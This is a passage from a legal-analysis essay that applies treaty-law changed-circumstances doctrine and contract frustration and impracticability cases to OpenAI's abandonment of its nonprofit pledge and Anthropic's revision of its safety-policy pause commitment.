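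### Racke and the Yugoslav war

In *Racke* (1998), the European Court of Justice, the highest court of what is now the European Union, did uphold a suspension based on changed circumstances. The European Community had signed a cooperation agreement with Yugoslavia in 1980 that lowered customs duties on Yugoslav goods. Either side could leave on six months' notice. In November 1991, with Yugoslavia at war and breaking apart, the Community's Council of ministers suspended the trade concessions without waiting for a notice period to run. Racke, a German importer of Yugoslav wine, was charged the full duty and argued that the suspension was unlawful.

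The court found that peace in Yugoslavia and institutions able to carry out the agreement throughout the country were essential conditions of the cooperation. Racke objected that some trade was continuing and that the Community could have kept charging the lower duty. The court replied that the rule does not require performance to be impossible. The concessions existed to stimulate trade with Yugoslavia, and there was no point in granting them while the country was breaking up.

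*Racke* differs from the Danube case mainly in how closely the change was connected to the treaty's purpose. Hungary and Slovakia could still use a dam after the fall of communism, but the Community could not build cooperation with a state that was ceasing to exist. The court found the rules complex and imprecise, so it asked only whether the Council had made a manifest error in applying them and did not decide for itself whether the change was fundamental. This makes the judgment a weaker precedent than its result suggests, and may be why Kolb can write that no international tribunal has found a fundamental change of circumstances since the Vienna Convention entered into force. Under a stricter standard of review, Racke's point that the Community's duty was no harder to perform might have carried more weight.

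### Ukraine and the mine ban

States are now arguing over how Article 62 applies to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention of 1997, whose members promise never "under any circumstances" to use, make, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel landmines. Russia never joined, and it has used such mines extensively in Ukraine since its full-scale invasion in 2022. Ukraine announced its decision to suspend the treaty from 17 July 2025 in a notice that the United Nations circulated as *Ukraine* (2025). The notice cites the Vienna Convention without naming an article, but the Ukrainian law behind it refers to Article 62, according to Human Rights Watch's *Ukraine Suspends Vital Mine Ban Treaty* (2025).

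Human Rights Watch's *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty Suspension* (2025) sets out Ukraine's reasoning and the group's case against it. Ukraine says it joined the mine ban in reliance on the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, in which Russia, Britain and the United States committed not to use force against it. Ukraine argues that it could not foresee a war with Russia, and that the invasion destroyed an essential basis of its consent.

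Human Rights Watch replies that Ukraine could have foreseen some kind of armed conflict. If Kolb is right about the word "foreseen", that is not quite the correct test, but the text of the mine ban provides better evidence. Under Article 20, a state that is at war when its notice of withdrawal runs out stays bound until the war is over, so the parties evidently did have in mind a member that wanted to leave while fighting. Ukraine's best answer, which Kolb considers arguable, is that nobody foresaw a member fighting an aggressor that was outside the treaty and free to use mines.

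Ukraine would also have difficulty meeting the other conditions. The Budapest assurances may have been essential to Ukraine's consent, but it is hard to see why they would have been essential to that of the treaty's more than 160 other members. And refraining from laying mines is the same act in war as in peace, although it burdens a country under invasion far more. Under the reasoning in *Fisheries Jurisdiction*, a heavier burden does not by itself make the obligation a different one.

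Human Rights Watch also argues that Article 62 does not apply to armed conflict, because Article 73 of the Vienna Convention sets aside questions arising from the outbreak of hostilities between states. That may defeat Ukraine's reliance on the Convention, but customary law would still have to determine whether the hostilities excuse Ukraine from its treaty obligations.

Belgium, Austria, Switzerland, Norway and Colombia sent the United Nations formal objections. In a single statement, Switzerland condemned Russia's war and its use of mines and denied that Ukraine's announcement had any legal effect. In December 2025 the treaty's members affirmed in the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Final report* (2025) that the treaty does not allow suspension. They did not address Article 62 in that finding. Kolb concludes that Ukraine remains bound for now and that it is "quite uncertain" whether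 Article 62 could help it. Ukraine still regarded the treaty as suspended at the start of December 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026).

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland responded to the same war by leaving under Article 20, which requires six months' notice and a full explanation of reasons. In the notices circulated by the United Nations, Estonia cited the "deteriorated security situation" (*Estonia*, 2025), and Finland said it had to be ready for long-lasting, large-scale warfare (*Finland*, 2025). Neither government had to prove that the change was fundamental or unforeseen, because Article 20 requires reasons but sets no standard for them. The other members regretted the departures but accepted that the five states were exercising a right. The last withdrawal, Poland's, took effect on 20 February 2026. Ukraine needed an excuse because it could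 not leave under Article 20 while at war, but the five states could, even for reasons that might well have failed under Article 62.

### Hungary's arguments and the labs' reasons

OpenAI and Anthropic gave reasons much like Hungary's. OpenAI's claim about viability is more striking than Hungary's, because Hungary said its project had become less profitable, while OpenAI estimated costs dozens of times the cash its donors had given. But the states at the Vienna conference refused to accept a shortage of money as a ground for ending a treaty. It is also unclear that the obligation changed. OpenAI had pledged to work as a nonprofit without needing a financial return. Expensive computing limited how much a nonprofit could achieve, but it did not change what the pledge required. To satisfy Article 62, OpenAI would have to show that the pledge was really to build advanced AI, and that everyone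 understood the nonprofit form as a means that depended on modest costs.

Iceland's case adds a difficulty for OpenAI, which had accepted donations and tax-exempt status as a nonprofit before it changed its structure. Like Iceland, OpenAI had received much of the benefit of its promise before it argued that the promise no longer fitted the circumstances.

Anthropic's argument from political change is stronger than Hungary's in one respect, because politics was closer to the purpose of its policy. Hungary's dams did not depend on socialism, whereas Anthropic had expected to work with governments on the safeguards for its most dangerous models. But this cooperation did not yet exist in 2023. Anthropic expected it, much as the gas supplier hoped for a second field, and the failure of an expectation is not a change in existing circumstances. Anthropic could argue instead that governments were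 more open to regulation in 2023 and later became hostile to it. That claim is about conditions at the time, and evidence could test it. Anthropic's collective action argument against pausing alone fails on the wording of Article 62 because it rests on a forecast.

Both companies also cite new knowledge. OpenAI learned how much computing power mattered, and Anthropic learned that its tests gave ambiguous results and that its highest safeguards might be more than any single company could achieve. (Whether learning a fact that was already true counts as a change at all is a separate problem.) Anthropic foresaw that it would learn more, since it provided for amending its commitments from the start. In the Danube case, similar provisions counted against Hungary, because a promise that can be adjusted to new knowledge does not have to end because of it. Anthropic can reply that it used its provisions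 as intended when it amended its policy. But it needed only the approval of its own board, whereas any adjustment in the Danube case required both Hungary and Czechoslovakia to agree.

That difference points to the analogy's main weakness, which is that a lab has no treaty partner. Article 62 depends on the parties' consent, and a court can look for their shared assumptions in the negotiations as well as the text, but nobody negotiates a unilateral pledge. The Danube judgment also protected a neighbor that had spent heavily on a joint project. OpenAI's donors are in a somewhat similar position, but it is harder to identify anyone who gave something up in return for Anthropic's pause commitment, so this argument for strictness is weaker in Anthropic's case. The argument about abuse is stronger. Slovakia could contest Hungary's account of what had changed, and five governments formally objected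 to Ukraine's, but no one had comparable standing to contest Anthropic's account before the company acted on it.

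## Higher cost versus a radically different obligation

Treaty law excuses a state only if a change radically transforms what it still has to do. Contract law draws a similar line, and contract disputes usually include exact figures for the extra cost. English courts apply frustration, and American courts apply impracticability and frustration of purpose. All three doctrines are only analogies for OpenAI's pledge.

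### The music hall and the coronation

English courts once held people to unconditional promises almost regardless of what happened. In *Paradine v Jane* (1647), a tenant still owed rent for the period when an army had driven him off the land. The modern exception comes from *Taylor v Caldwell* (1863), in which a music hall burned down before the people who had hired it could hold their concerts. The court excused both sides, reasoning that they must have known from the start that the concerts needed the hall, so the contract depended on an unspoken condition that the hall would still exist. A party could be excused only if it was not at fault and had not guaranteed the hall's survival.

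In *Krell v. Henry* (1903), the Court of Appeal extended the exception to a case in which the property was undamaged. In June 1902 C. S. Henry agreed to pay £75 for the daytime use of Paul Krell's flat in Pall Mall, London, on the two days when King Edward VII's coronation processions were due to pass, and he paid £25 in advance. Then the King fell seriously ill, the processions did not take place on those days, and Henry refused to pay the other £50. He could still have used the flat, and the letters that formed the contract did not mention the coronation. But a notice in the flat's windows had offered them for viewing the procession, and the court concluded that both men regarded the procession as "the foundation of the contract", so it excused Henry from paying the balance.

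Lord Justice Vaughan Williams asked what the foundation of the contract was, whether the event prevented performance, and whether the event was one that the parties could not reasonably have had in mind. He used "performance" to mean more than the physical act, since Henry could have paid the £50.

To show the limits of the rule, the judge imagined a customer who hires a cab at a high price to take him to the Derby, the horse race at Epsom. If the organizers cancel the race, the customer still owes the fare. The driver knows why the customer wants to go, and the price reflects it, but he is selling a ride that any cab could provide. Krell, by contrast, was selling a view of the procession. One side's purpose is therefore the foundation of a contract only if it defines what the two sides are exchanging, and it is not enough that the other side knows about it.

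Krell's lawyers objected that this would make an owner insure his customer against disappointment without being paid for it. Lord Justice Romer took the point seriously and agreed with the result only "with some doubt", because Henry might have accepted the risk that the procession would be cancelled.

The same court refused an excuse in *Herne Bay Steam Boat Company v Hutton*. Hutton had hired a steamboat to take people to see the King review the naval fleet at Spithead, and then to take them round the fleet. The same illness cancelled the review, but the ships were still there. Vaughan Williams held that the review was only one of Hutton's purposes and not the foundation of the contract. What each customer could still get explains the two decisions better than what he wanted, since both wanted a royal event. Hutton could still have much of what he had paid for, while Henry could have only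 an expensive room.

### Seventy-eight houses and a closed canal

The leading English decision on rising costs is *Davis Contractors v Fareham Urban DC* (1956), decided by the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. In July 1946 a building firm agreed to build 78 houses for a local council within eight months, at a largely fixed price. Skilled labor was scarce after the war, and the work took 22 months. It cost the builders £115,233, 22 percent more than the £94,424 the council paid. They argued that the shortage had ended the original contract, so the council owed them a reasonable price for the work instead.

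An arbitrator agreed, because both sides had made the contract on the basis that enough labor and materials would be available. The Lords unanimously disagreed. Lord Radcliffe thought the arbitrator's finding was true of most contracts, since anyone who promises to finish in eight months assumes it can be done. In his view, frustration requires circumstances that would make performance "a thing radically different from that which was undertaken". The promisor must be able to say, "It was not this that I promised to do." But the builders had built the 78 houses they promised. Lord Reid added that a builder who works for a definite sum takes the risk that the job will cost more than expected.

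The Lords also wanted to know when the contract had ended. The builders' lawyers could not give a date, and Lord Morton thought this showed the weakness of their case, because a contract must end at some particular time. Lord Reid accepted that a gradual change might be enough, but said he would still begin by asking when the contract ended. Lord Radcliffe refused to ask what the parties would have agreed had they known the future, because nobody could answer that question. The argument "I would not have promised had I known" depends on an answer to it.

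Egypt's closure of the Suez Canal in November 1956 produced larger increases. In *Tsakiroglou v Noblee Thorl* (1961), a seller had agreed to ship Sudanese groundnuts to Hamburg and refused to send them round the Cape of Good Hope, which would have exactly doubled the freight. The House of Lords held that the contract was not frustrated. The nuts could still reach Hamburg, and freight was only part of the seller's costs, so its total costs would have risen by much less than 100 percent. In *The Massalia*, another English court had released a shipowner from a contract to carry iron ore because the Cape route cost 195 shillings a ton instead of 134. The Court of Appeal overruled that decision in *The Eugenia* (1964).

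### The American rules and their percentages

The Uniform Commercial Code is a model statute that almost every American state has adopted. Section 2-615 excuses a seller of goods when an event contrary to a basic assumption of the contract makes performance impracticable, unless the seller took on a greater obligation. Under the official comment, an increase in cost alone is no excuse unless it comes from an unforeseen event that "alters the essential nature of the performance". The cause of an increase therefore matters as well as its size. A rise in market prices does not qualify by itself, because people agree on fixed prices to protect against such a rise. A war, embargo or crop failure that cuts off supplies and drives up costs may qualify.

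The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981) covers contracts of all kinds. It summarizes the law and is not a statute, but courts often follow it. Section 261 states the rule on impracticability, and section 265 covers frustration of purpose, the American counterpart of the rule in *Krell*. Both require an event that contradicts a basic assumption of the contract and is not the promisor's fault. Neither applies if the contract or its circumstances indicate a different result.

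Section 261 concerns a promised act that has become extremely burdensome, while section 265 concerns a contract whose principal purpose for the promisor has been substantially defeated, even if the act is as easy as ever. The official comment to section 265 requires that purpose to be so basic that, as both sides understand, the deal would make little sense without it. Losing money on the deal is not enough.

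In 1966 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., decided *Transatlantic Financing Corporation v. United States*, the best-known American case on extra cost. A ship's operator had agreed to carry wheat from Texas to Iran for about $305,800. Egypt blocked the Suez Canal while the ship was at sea, and the detour around the Cape of Good Hope added about 3,000 miles to a 10,000-mile voyage. The operator sued for the extra cost of $43,972, or 14 percent of the price.

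The court required that something unexpected had happened, that neither agreement nor custom had assigned the risk of it, and that it had made performance commercially impracticable. The operator failed the third requirement because the wheat could survive the longer voyage, the ship and crew were fit for it, and the operator was in the best position to estimate the cost of another route and insure against it. The court also objected to the remedy the operator sought. If the contract had ended, the operator should have asked for a fair price for the whole voyage, but it wanted to keep the contract price and add the extra cost.

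In *Iowa Elec. Light and Power Co. v. Atlas Corp* (1978), a federal trial court considered a much larger cost increase. In 1973 Atlas had agreed to supply a power company with uranium concentrate at a base price of $7.10 a pound, rising in steps to $8.45. Atlas blamed its rising costs on the Arab oil embargo, inflation and new environmental and safety rules, among other things. The court put Atlas's costs at 52.2 percent above the contract price, for a loss of about $2.7 million, but refused to excuse Atlas or adjust the price. It noted that courts had generally not excused parties for cost increases of 50 to 58 percent. Atlas had also caused part of the increase by processing poorer ore when high market prices made that worthwhile.

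The Iowa court left open whether drastic cost increases might call for a more generous rule. An appeals court later reversed the judgment, holding that the Iowa court had no jurisdiction over Atlas, so the decision has useful reasoning but little authority.

Courts have occasionally excused a promisor because of cost. In *Mineral Park Land Co. v. Howard* (1916), builders had agreed to take all the gravel they needed for a bridge from one landowner's property. The remaining gravel lay under water, and extracting it would have cost ten to twelve times the usual amount. California's highest court excused them from taking it. The D.C. Circuit quoted the decision for the rule that a thing is impracticable when it can be done only at an "excessive and unreasonable cost".

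| Case | What the promisor had to do | Increase | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Transatlantic* (1966) | Carry wheat to Iran | 14% of the contract price | No excuse |
| *Davis Contractors* (1956) | Build 78 houses | Costs 22% above the amount paid | No excuse |
| *The Massalia* | Carry iron ore | Shipping cost up 46% | Excused, but overruled in 1964 |
| *Iowa Electric* (1978) | Supply uranium | Costs 52% above the contract price | No excuse; reversed on jurisdiction |
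| *Tsakiroglou* (1961) | Ship groundnuts to Hamburg | Freight doubled | No excuse |
| *Mineral Park* (1916) | Extract and pay for gravel | Ten to twelve times the usual cost | Excused |

Some of these percentages measure total costs and others only freight, and none of the courts set a threshold. But a promisor whose only argument is that its costs rose should expect to lose if the increase is 50 percent, and may well lose if costs have doubled.

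American tariffs revived the issue in 2025. Morgan Lewis' *Tariff-Related Commercial Litigation* (2025), a law firm's guide for businesses, describes companies turning to impracticability and frustration of purpose where their contracts might not make clear who bears the cost of a tariff. The firm found only a handful of cases to guide these companies. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that President Donald Trump had imposed under emergency powers. Clyde & Co's *SCOTUS Invalidates Trump Administration's IEEPA Tariffs and US Administration Response* (2026) notes that the Court gave no guidance on private contracts.

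Section 2-615 also protects a seller who fails to deliver because it obeyed a government order in good faith, even if the order later turns out to be invalid. This helps little with tariffs, because a tariff makes delivery more expensive without forbidding it. The seller would still have to show an extreme increase in cost, and the older cases suggest that a 25 percent tariff would fall well short. An importer that recovers the invalid duties would have an even weaker claim.

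### OpenAI's capital needs

OpenAI's figures are on a different scale. In *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, a response to Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI (2024) wrote that its founders Greg Brockman and Sam Altman initially planned to raise $100 million. Musk urged them to announce a $1 billion commitment to avoid "sounding hopeless". The nonprofit raised about $137 million in cash, less than $45 million of it from Musk. In early 2017 the founders realized that AGI would take "billions of dollars per year". By 2019 OpenAI estimated a total of around $10 billion, and in December 2024 it cited the hundreds of billions that major companies were investing.

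OpenAI had never agreed to build AGI at a fixed price, so there is no contract price to measure the increase against. The 2019 estimate is 100 times the first fundraising plan and about 73 times the cash raised, a much larger multiple than in *Mineral Park*, but these figures measure different things. The $100 million was a fundraising target, the $137 million was what donors gave, the $10 billion was an estimate of the cost of building AGI, and the hundreds of billions were the spending of a whole industry. Against the $1 billion that Musk wanted to announce, the 2019 estimate is only a tenfold increase. Donors gave more than the founders had first planned to raise, so the original plan for funding a nonprofit did not fall short, but OpenAI came to want something that cost far more.

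The Lords' question about dates is also hard for OpenAI to answer. If the pledge stopped binding in early 2017, when the founders realized how much computing they would need, OpenAI kept working as a nonprofit for about two years after its promise to do so ended. If it stopped binding in 2019, no outside event marks the date, only a new estimate and a new corporate structure. OpenAI could say that its understanding changed gradually, but the builders' difficulties also developed gradually.

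### Which promise became more expensive

Even a hundredfold cost increase helps a promisor only if it raises the cost of keeping the promise. Building AGI became vastly more expensive, but computing prices do not directly raise the cost of obeying a restriction such as staying a nonprofit. Similarly, if a museum has promised free admission and the price of paintings rises tenfold, it can buy fewer paintings, but letting visitors in free costs no more. In *Mineral Park*, by contrast, the builders had promised to extract the gravel, so the cost of extraction was a cost of keeping their promise.

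OpenAI can reply that the restriction indirectly costs it the investment it has to turn down. A nonprofit gave up little by refusing shareholders when $100 million seemed enough, but once it needed $10 billion, refusing them meant losing its place among the leading developers. This is true, but courts do not usually excuse a promisor because breaking the promise has become more profitable. By 1977 Atlas was selling uranium for about $9 a pound when the market price was $43. The Iowa court compared the contract price with Atlas's production cost, and did not count the sales it was missing as a cost. The case for ignoring missed opportunities is even stronger for a promise to work without a need for financial return, because that is a promise to give up such opportunities.

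Anthropic could keep its pause commitment either by putting adequate safeguards in place or by not training and deploying the model. It later said that some safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. This is a serious argument about the first option, but it leaves the second open, much as ships could still go round the Cape after the canal closed. Not training a model could cost Anthropic a great deal of revenue, but the company had foreseen that kind of cost when it promised to manage its finances so that it could support a pause.

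### Whether the restriction defeated the mission

OpenAI's best reply is frustration of purpose. It could argue that the nonprofit form was only a means to the mission, and that once donations could not pay for AGI, keeping the form would have defeated the point of the promise. OpenAI wrote in March 2024 that its mission "means both building safe and beneficial AGI" and helping to spread the benefits widely. If that is the mission, a nonprofit that could not afford to build AGI would have lost its purpose, just as the rental of the flat in Krell did when the procession it was meant for did not take place.

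*Krell* requires that both sides understood the purpose as the foundation of the deal. The best evidence in that case came from Krell's side, in the notice in his windows. OpenAI would likewise need evidence from its donors or the public. It has some from Musk, a large donor, who wrote to OpenAI in December 2018 that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough, and that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". He evidently saw little point in a modestly funded lab, but he wrote this three years after the pledge, and other donors had given about two-thirds of the cash.

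The 2015 announcement is better evidence of what people understood at the time. It said that when human-level AI came within reach, it would be important to have a leading research institution that could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. The word "leading" supports OpenAI, because a lab with $137 million could not have stayed among the leaders for long. But the rest of the sentence supports keeping the restriction, because a lab that owes its investors a return has more reason to put its own interests first.

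A more basic objection is that the mission never required OpenAI to build AGI itself. If a university or a rival company built it and humanity benefited, the mission would have succeeded. OpenAI's 2018 charter said it would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others reach this outcome. In 2019 it planned to pursue the mission "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI", which makes building AGI the main method rather than the goal. In its December 2024 post, OpenAI described the mission as "a continuous objective rather than just building any single system".

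A nonprofit with OpenAI's donations could have researched safety, published its methods, tested other developers' systems and advised governments. OpenAI is therefore closer to Hutton, who could still take his passengers round the fleet, than to Henry.

OpenAI can answer that such work would have had little effect unless OpenAI had a leading model of its own. Researchers at a lab far behind the frontier may not be able to study the most capable systems, and rivals have little reason to follow its example. OpenAI says its own progress helped bring about competition and new safety work elsewhere. This argument is serious, and it would succeed if a poorer OpenAI would have had almost no influence, but we can only guess how much it would have had. Reduced influence is not enough, because the legal test is whether the purpose was substantially defeated, and a less effective nonprofit could still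 have served that purpose.

OpenAI's position also differs from that of Henry, the customer in *Krell*. The court excused Henry from paying because what he was due to receive had lost its value. OpenAI, like Iceland, had already received much of the benefit of its promise, and that benefit had not lost its value. The closest match to Henry would be a donor who had pledged further gifts and wanted to stop paying because the money could no longer achieve its purpose.

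A successful frustration argument would also have given OpenAI less than it wanted. Frustration ends the contract for both sides, so Henry kept his £50 but had no claim to the rooms. OpenAI wanted to keep the organization, its assets and its mission but drop one restriction, much as the shipping company in *Transatlantic* tried to keep the contract price and add to it. OpenAI was asking to change the promise. American courts have rarely granted such requests in contract cases, and *Alcoa v. Essex* (1980) is the famous exception. Charity law has its own tests for purposes and restrictions that have become impracticable.

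Even if OpenAI overcame these objections, it would still have to answer the last question in *Krell*, which depends on whether its founders could reasonably have had a steep rise in computing costs in mind in 2015.

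## Foreseeable changes and who bears the risk

Courts usually treat a party that could foresee a risk and promised anyway as having accepted that risk. The party could have asked for a better price, added a condition or refused. If a court later excuses the party, it keeps whatever it gained by promising without conditions, while the other side suffers a loss it thought the promise covered.

Whether an event excuses a promisor depends heavily on how likely it looked when the promise was made. A foreseen event is one the parties had in mind. A foreseeable event is one they should have considered, whether or not they did. A merely imaginable event is one that someone could have thought of but that a careful person would have had no reason to plan for. An event that both sides foresaw usually counts against the promisor, while a merely imaginable one rarely does. Most disputes are about foreseeable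 events that nobody discussed.

### A car dealer's lease

The Supreme Court of California gave a well-known statement of the strict view in *Lloyd v. Murphy* (1944). On 4 August 1941, William Murphy agreed to lease a site in Beverly Hills for five years to sell new cars. On 1 January 1942, weeks after the United States entered the Second World War, the federal government stopped the sale of new cars, and later that month it allowed sales only to buyers with priority. The landlords told Murphy he could sublet the site or use it for any legitimate business. They also offered to lower the rent if he could not operate profitably, but he left in March.

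Justice Traynor wrote that a contract should provide for a foreseeable risk, and that the lack of such a provision "gives rise to the inference that the risk was assumed". Murphy had to prove that he could not reasonably have foreseen the restrictions. The court noted that when he signed, it was common knowledge that a 1940 law let the president allocate materials for defense, that the car industry was converting to military production, and that the army had occupied Iceland and Greenland. Car sales were also soaring because the public expected a shortage. An experienced dealer could hardly have missed all this. Murphy would probably have lost even if the restrictions had been unforeseeable, because the site was still valuable and the landlords soon found other tenants.

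In a companion case, the Supreme Court of California applied the same rule to a lease signed in March 1940, when there was much less reason to expect wartime limits on tire sales. The court still found that the tenant had not proved the limits were beyond reasonable foresight.

This reasoning is weak where it infers from a contract's silence that the promisor accepted the risk. People leave foreseeable events out of contracts for many reasons, such as the expense of negotiating over them. Fire was a well-known risk for music halls in Victorian London, yet the court in *Taylor v Caldwell* excused both sides when one burned down. Section 261 of the American *Restatement* is less strict than Traynor's rule, because its official comment says that an event can contradict a basic assumption of the contract even if the parties foresaw it or could have foreseen it.

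### The salvage ship and the London lease

English courts also treat foreseeability as a matter of degree. The Court of Appeal case *Edwinton Commercial Corporation v Tsavliris Russ Worldwide Salvage Towage Ltd* (2007), usually called *The Sea Angel*, arose from the wreck of a tanker near Karachi in 2003. Tsavliris, a salvage company, hired a small ship for up to 20 days at $13,000 a day to help unload the wreck. The ship finished its work with about three days of the hire left, but the port authority held it for about three months because it wanted payment or security for the tanker's pollution. Tsavliris stopped paying and argued that the detention had ended the contract by mid-October.

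The Court of Appeal disagreed. Lord Justice Rix observed that "most events are to a greater or lesser degree foreseeable", so foreseeability alone cannot settle a case. He weighed it with the terms of the contract, the parties' assumptions about risk, the nature of the event and the prospects for performance. The less foreseeable an event was "in its type and its impact", the more it supports an excuse. He also quoted a textbook's test for events that the parties did not actually foresee. Such an event suggests that a party accepted the risk only if the parties could reasonably have seen it as "a real possibility".

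These factors weighed against Tsavliris. Salvage companies knew that port authorities sometimes detain ships unreasonably, and the industry's standard terms provided for paying the salvor when that happened. The details of this detention may have been unprecedented, but Rix thought that unreasonable detentions by port authorities were all versions of the same risk. Tsavliris's managing director had also expected from the start that negotiations might take about three months.

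The result in the High Court's *Canary Wharf v. EMA* (2019) depended partly on how broadly the judge described the event. In August 2011 the European Medicines Agency, a European Union body, agreed to lease offices in London for 25 years. After Britain voted in 2016 to leave the EU, the agency told its landlord that it would treat Brexit as ending the lease.

Mr Justice Marcus Smith relied on expert reports about British politics in 2011, which he said helped him distance himself from the debate of 2019. He found that Brexit had been foreseeable in 2011 only "as a theoretical possibility". Property lawyers began to consider Brexit clauses around 2016, so he drew no conclusion from the lease's lack of one.

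The agency still lost, partly because the judge thought it foreseeable that over 25 years something beyond its control might force it to leave. It had asked for a right to end the lease early, but the landlord had refused. The agency signed anyway, in return for incentives that such a right would have reduced. It could also transfer or sublet the offices if it moved out. It had therefore accepted the general risk of having to move, although nobody had anticipated the particular cause.

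A promisor will tend to describe an event narrowly, so that it looks surprising, and a promisee will describe it broadly. One way to choose between the descriptions is to consider what protection a careful promisor could have asked for. The agency did not need to predict Brexit to want a right to leave early, because such a right works whatever the reason for leaving. But a very broad description would make every event foreseeable, since everyone knows that circumstances may change. The description has to be specific enough that someone could have written a sensible clause to cover the event.

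### Who could better prevent or insure against the loss

When two parties could foresee a risk equally well, foresight is little help in deciding who should bear it. In *Impossibility and Related Doctrines in Contract Law*, Posner and Rosenfield (1977) argued on economic grounds that the law should place a risk on whichever party can avoid it or bear it at lower cost, as Shawn Bayern explains in a 2019 review for Jotwell, an online law journal. Economists call that party the superior risk bearer.

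Suppose a boatyard is building a yacht, and there is a 2 percent chance that a fire will destroy it and cause a loss of $500,000. If the buyer carries the risk, his expected loss is $10,000. The yard can halve the chance of a fire by spending $3,000 on sprinklers, but the buyer has no control over the yard. If the yard carries the risk and installs the sprinklers, its expected cost is $8,000, made up of $3,000 for the sprinklers and an expected loss of $5,000. The two sides can then raise the price by $9,000, which leaves each $1,000 better off. Posner and Rosenfield concluded that rational parties would want the yard to carry the risk, so a court should assume they intended this when the contract does not assign the risk.

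When a risk cannot be prevented at reasonable cost, the test places it on the better insurer. That is the side that can estimate the likelihood and size of the loss at lower cost, and can buy insurance or spread the loss over many transactions. The court in *Transatlantic* reasoned similarly about the ship's operator.

Critics doubt that courts could apply the test. The contract scholar Melvin Eisenberg has argued that it would probably be impossible to administer. A judge would have to compare the costs of precautions and insurance years later, with each side claiming that the other could have managed more cheaply. Bayern adds that parties may care about things other than reducing these costs, in which case nobody can predict which rule they would have chosen. In *Economic Analysis of Contract Law After Three Decades* (2003), Eric Posner argued more broadly that simple economic models of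 contract law leave out important variables, and that adding them usually produces models that give no definite answer or require too much of courts.

Benoliel (2020), in *The Impossibility Doctrine in Commercial Contracts*, examined 1,926 contracts that companies disclosed to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Most of the parties had not adopted the superior risk bearer rule, though they were free to. According to Bayern, a majority kept the ordinary legal rule, and none of the others explicitly used Posner and Rosenfield's formula. This counts against the claim that rational parties want the economic rule, but less strongly than it may seem, because the ordinary rule applies without any drafting and a company may not think a remote event worth a lawyer's time.

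The ordinary rule isn't precise either. In Givati's (2024) view, even the COVID-19 pandemic, which led more to renegotiation than to lawsuits, left the law of excuse as vague as before.

The economic test gives a mixed result for a public pledge. OpenAI was much better placed than the public to estimate what its research would cost, and it alone could choose the pledge's wording. But the test also depends on who can bear a loss most easily, and a loss spread over millions of people may hurt each of them less than it would hurt one organization. The argument about prices does not apply, because the public did not negotiate and could not have paid less for a weaker pledge. The point about information remains, and it counts against both OpenAI and Anthropic, since Anthropic could judge better than its readers whether competitors would keep going during a pause.

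### What OpenAI's founders knew in 2015

Emails made public through Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI's replies to it show some of what the founders were considering before they announced the nonprofit. On 20 November 2015 Altman told Musk the plan was a Delaware nonprofit. Musk replied that the structure did not seem optimal and that it was "probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit". A C corp is an ordinary American business corporation. OpenAI (2024) published the exchange in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* as evidence that Musk had questioned the nonprofit form from the start.

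The email is weaker evidence of foresight than it first appears, because Musk's stated concern was how researchers would be paid, not the cost of computing. The plan at the time was to give them a nonprofit salary plus shares in Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman then ran, and Musk thought this would confuse their incentives. By Brockman's account, Musk also said at a July 2017 meeting that a nonprofit had definitely been the right form early on. But the email does show that the founders knew of an alternative with shareholders and deliberately chose the restriction. The medicines agency likewise knew what an exit right was and signed without one.

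The email of 22 November is more relevant. In it, Musk urged the others to announce $1 billion because he thought their own figure looked hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. On launch day he told the new team that other organizations had them "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin". The founders therefore knew that their rivals were far richer and that a shortage of money could make the project look futile.

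Musk also offered to cover whatever other donors did not provide. The offer implied ten times the budget the founders had planned, which gave them some reason to think they had dealt with the risk. Relying on one donor was itself an obvious risk. But even the full $1 billion would not have covered one year of the funding need that OpenAI identified in early 2017.

Other evidence supports OpenAI's statement that its founders then thought ideas mattered more than computing clusters. In its 2015 announcement, OpenAI said it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the $1 billion in the next few years. In September 2016 it was negotiating to pay Microsoft $10 million for three years of cloud computing with a list price of $60 million. An organization that expected to need billions would not have planned on that scale. Sutskever, OpenAI's research chief, also ranked clusters below ideas in a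 February 2016 email, though OpenAI's copy shows he thought computers might be too slow as well.

The founders could have found some warning in published research. In 2012 Sutskever and two colleagues won a major image-recognition contest with a neural network trained on two graphics processors, which are far faster for this work than ordinary chips. The same year, a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network on images from YouTube. By 2015 anyone in the field could see that faster hardware had contributed to its recent successes.

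It was harder to foresee how quickly the need for hardware would grow. *AI and Compute*, published by OpenAI in 2018 and the best-known measurement of the trend, found that the computing used in the largest training runs had doubled every three to four months since 2012, or grown roughly tenfold a year. At that rate, and with constant hardware prices, a $10,000 training run becomes a $1 billion one in five years. The early data points were public in 2015, but they covered only about three years, and few people would have based a budget on such a forecast. A fair judge would have to set aside how obvious the trend looks now, as Marcus Smith did with Brexit.

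The tests give different answers for 2015. The cost increase passes Kolb's reading of Article 62, because there is little sign that the founders actually foresaw it. It would probably fail under *Lloyd v. Murphy*, since OpenAI would have to prove that experts who knew how much their rivals were spending could not reasonably have foreseen a need for much more money. The result under *The Sea Angel* is mixed, because a shortage of donations was a real possibility but a shortage this large was much less foreseeable. The founders could have protected themselves without predicting the trend in computing, by writing that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit for as long as donations could pay for its work.

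### The second surprise

OpenAI argued in December 2024 that it "once again" needed to raise more capital than it had imagined. But foresight depends on what a promisor knew when it made the promise at issue. In the Canary Wharf case, both sides agreed that the relevant date was August 2011, when the agency committed itself to the lease, not October 2014, when the lease was formally concluded. For the capped-profit structure, the relevant date is March 2019, when OpenAI announced it, so what the founders failed to foresee in 2015 cannot excuse OpenAI from that structure's limits.

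By 2019 OpenAI had plenty of warning. Its needs had already far outgrown its founders' first fundraising plan. Sutskever had written in July 2017 that spending on hardware would have to rise exponentially every year, and *AI and Compute* had quantified the trend. That analysis also said that cost would eventually limit growth, so it did not forecast spending in the hundreds of billions. But an organization that has misjudged its needs so badly once has good reason to doubt its next estimate. When OpenAI wrote "once again", it was describing a problem it had already experienced.

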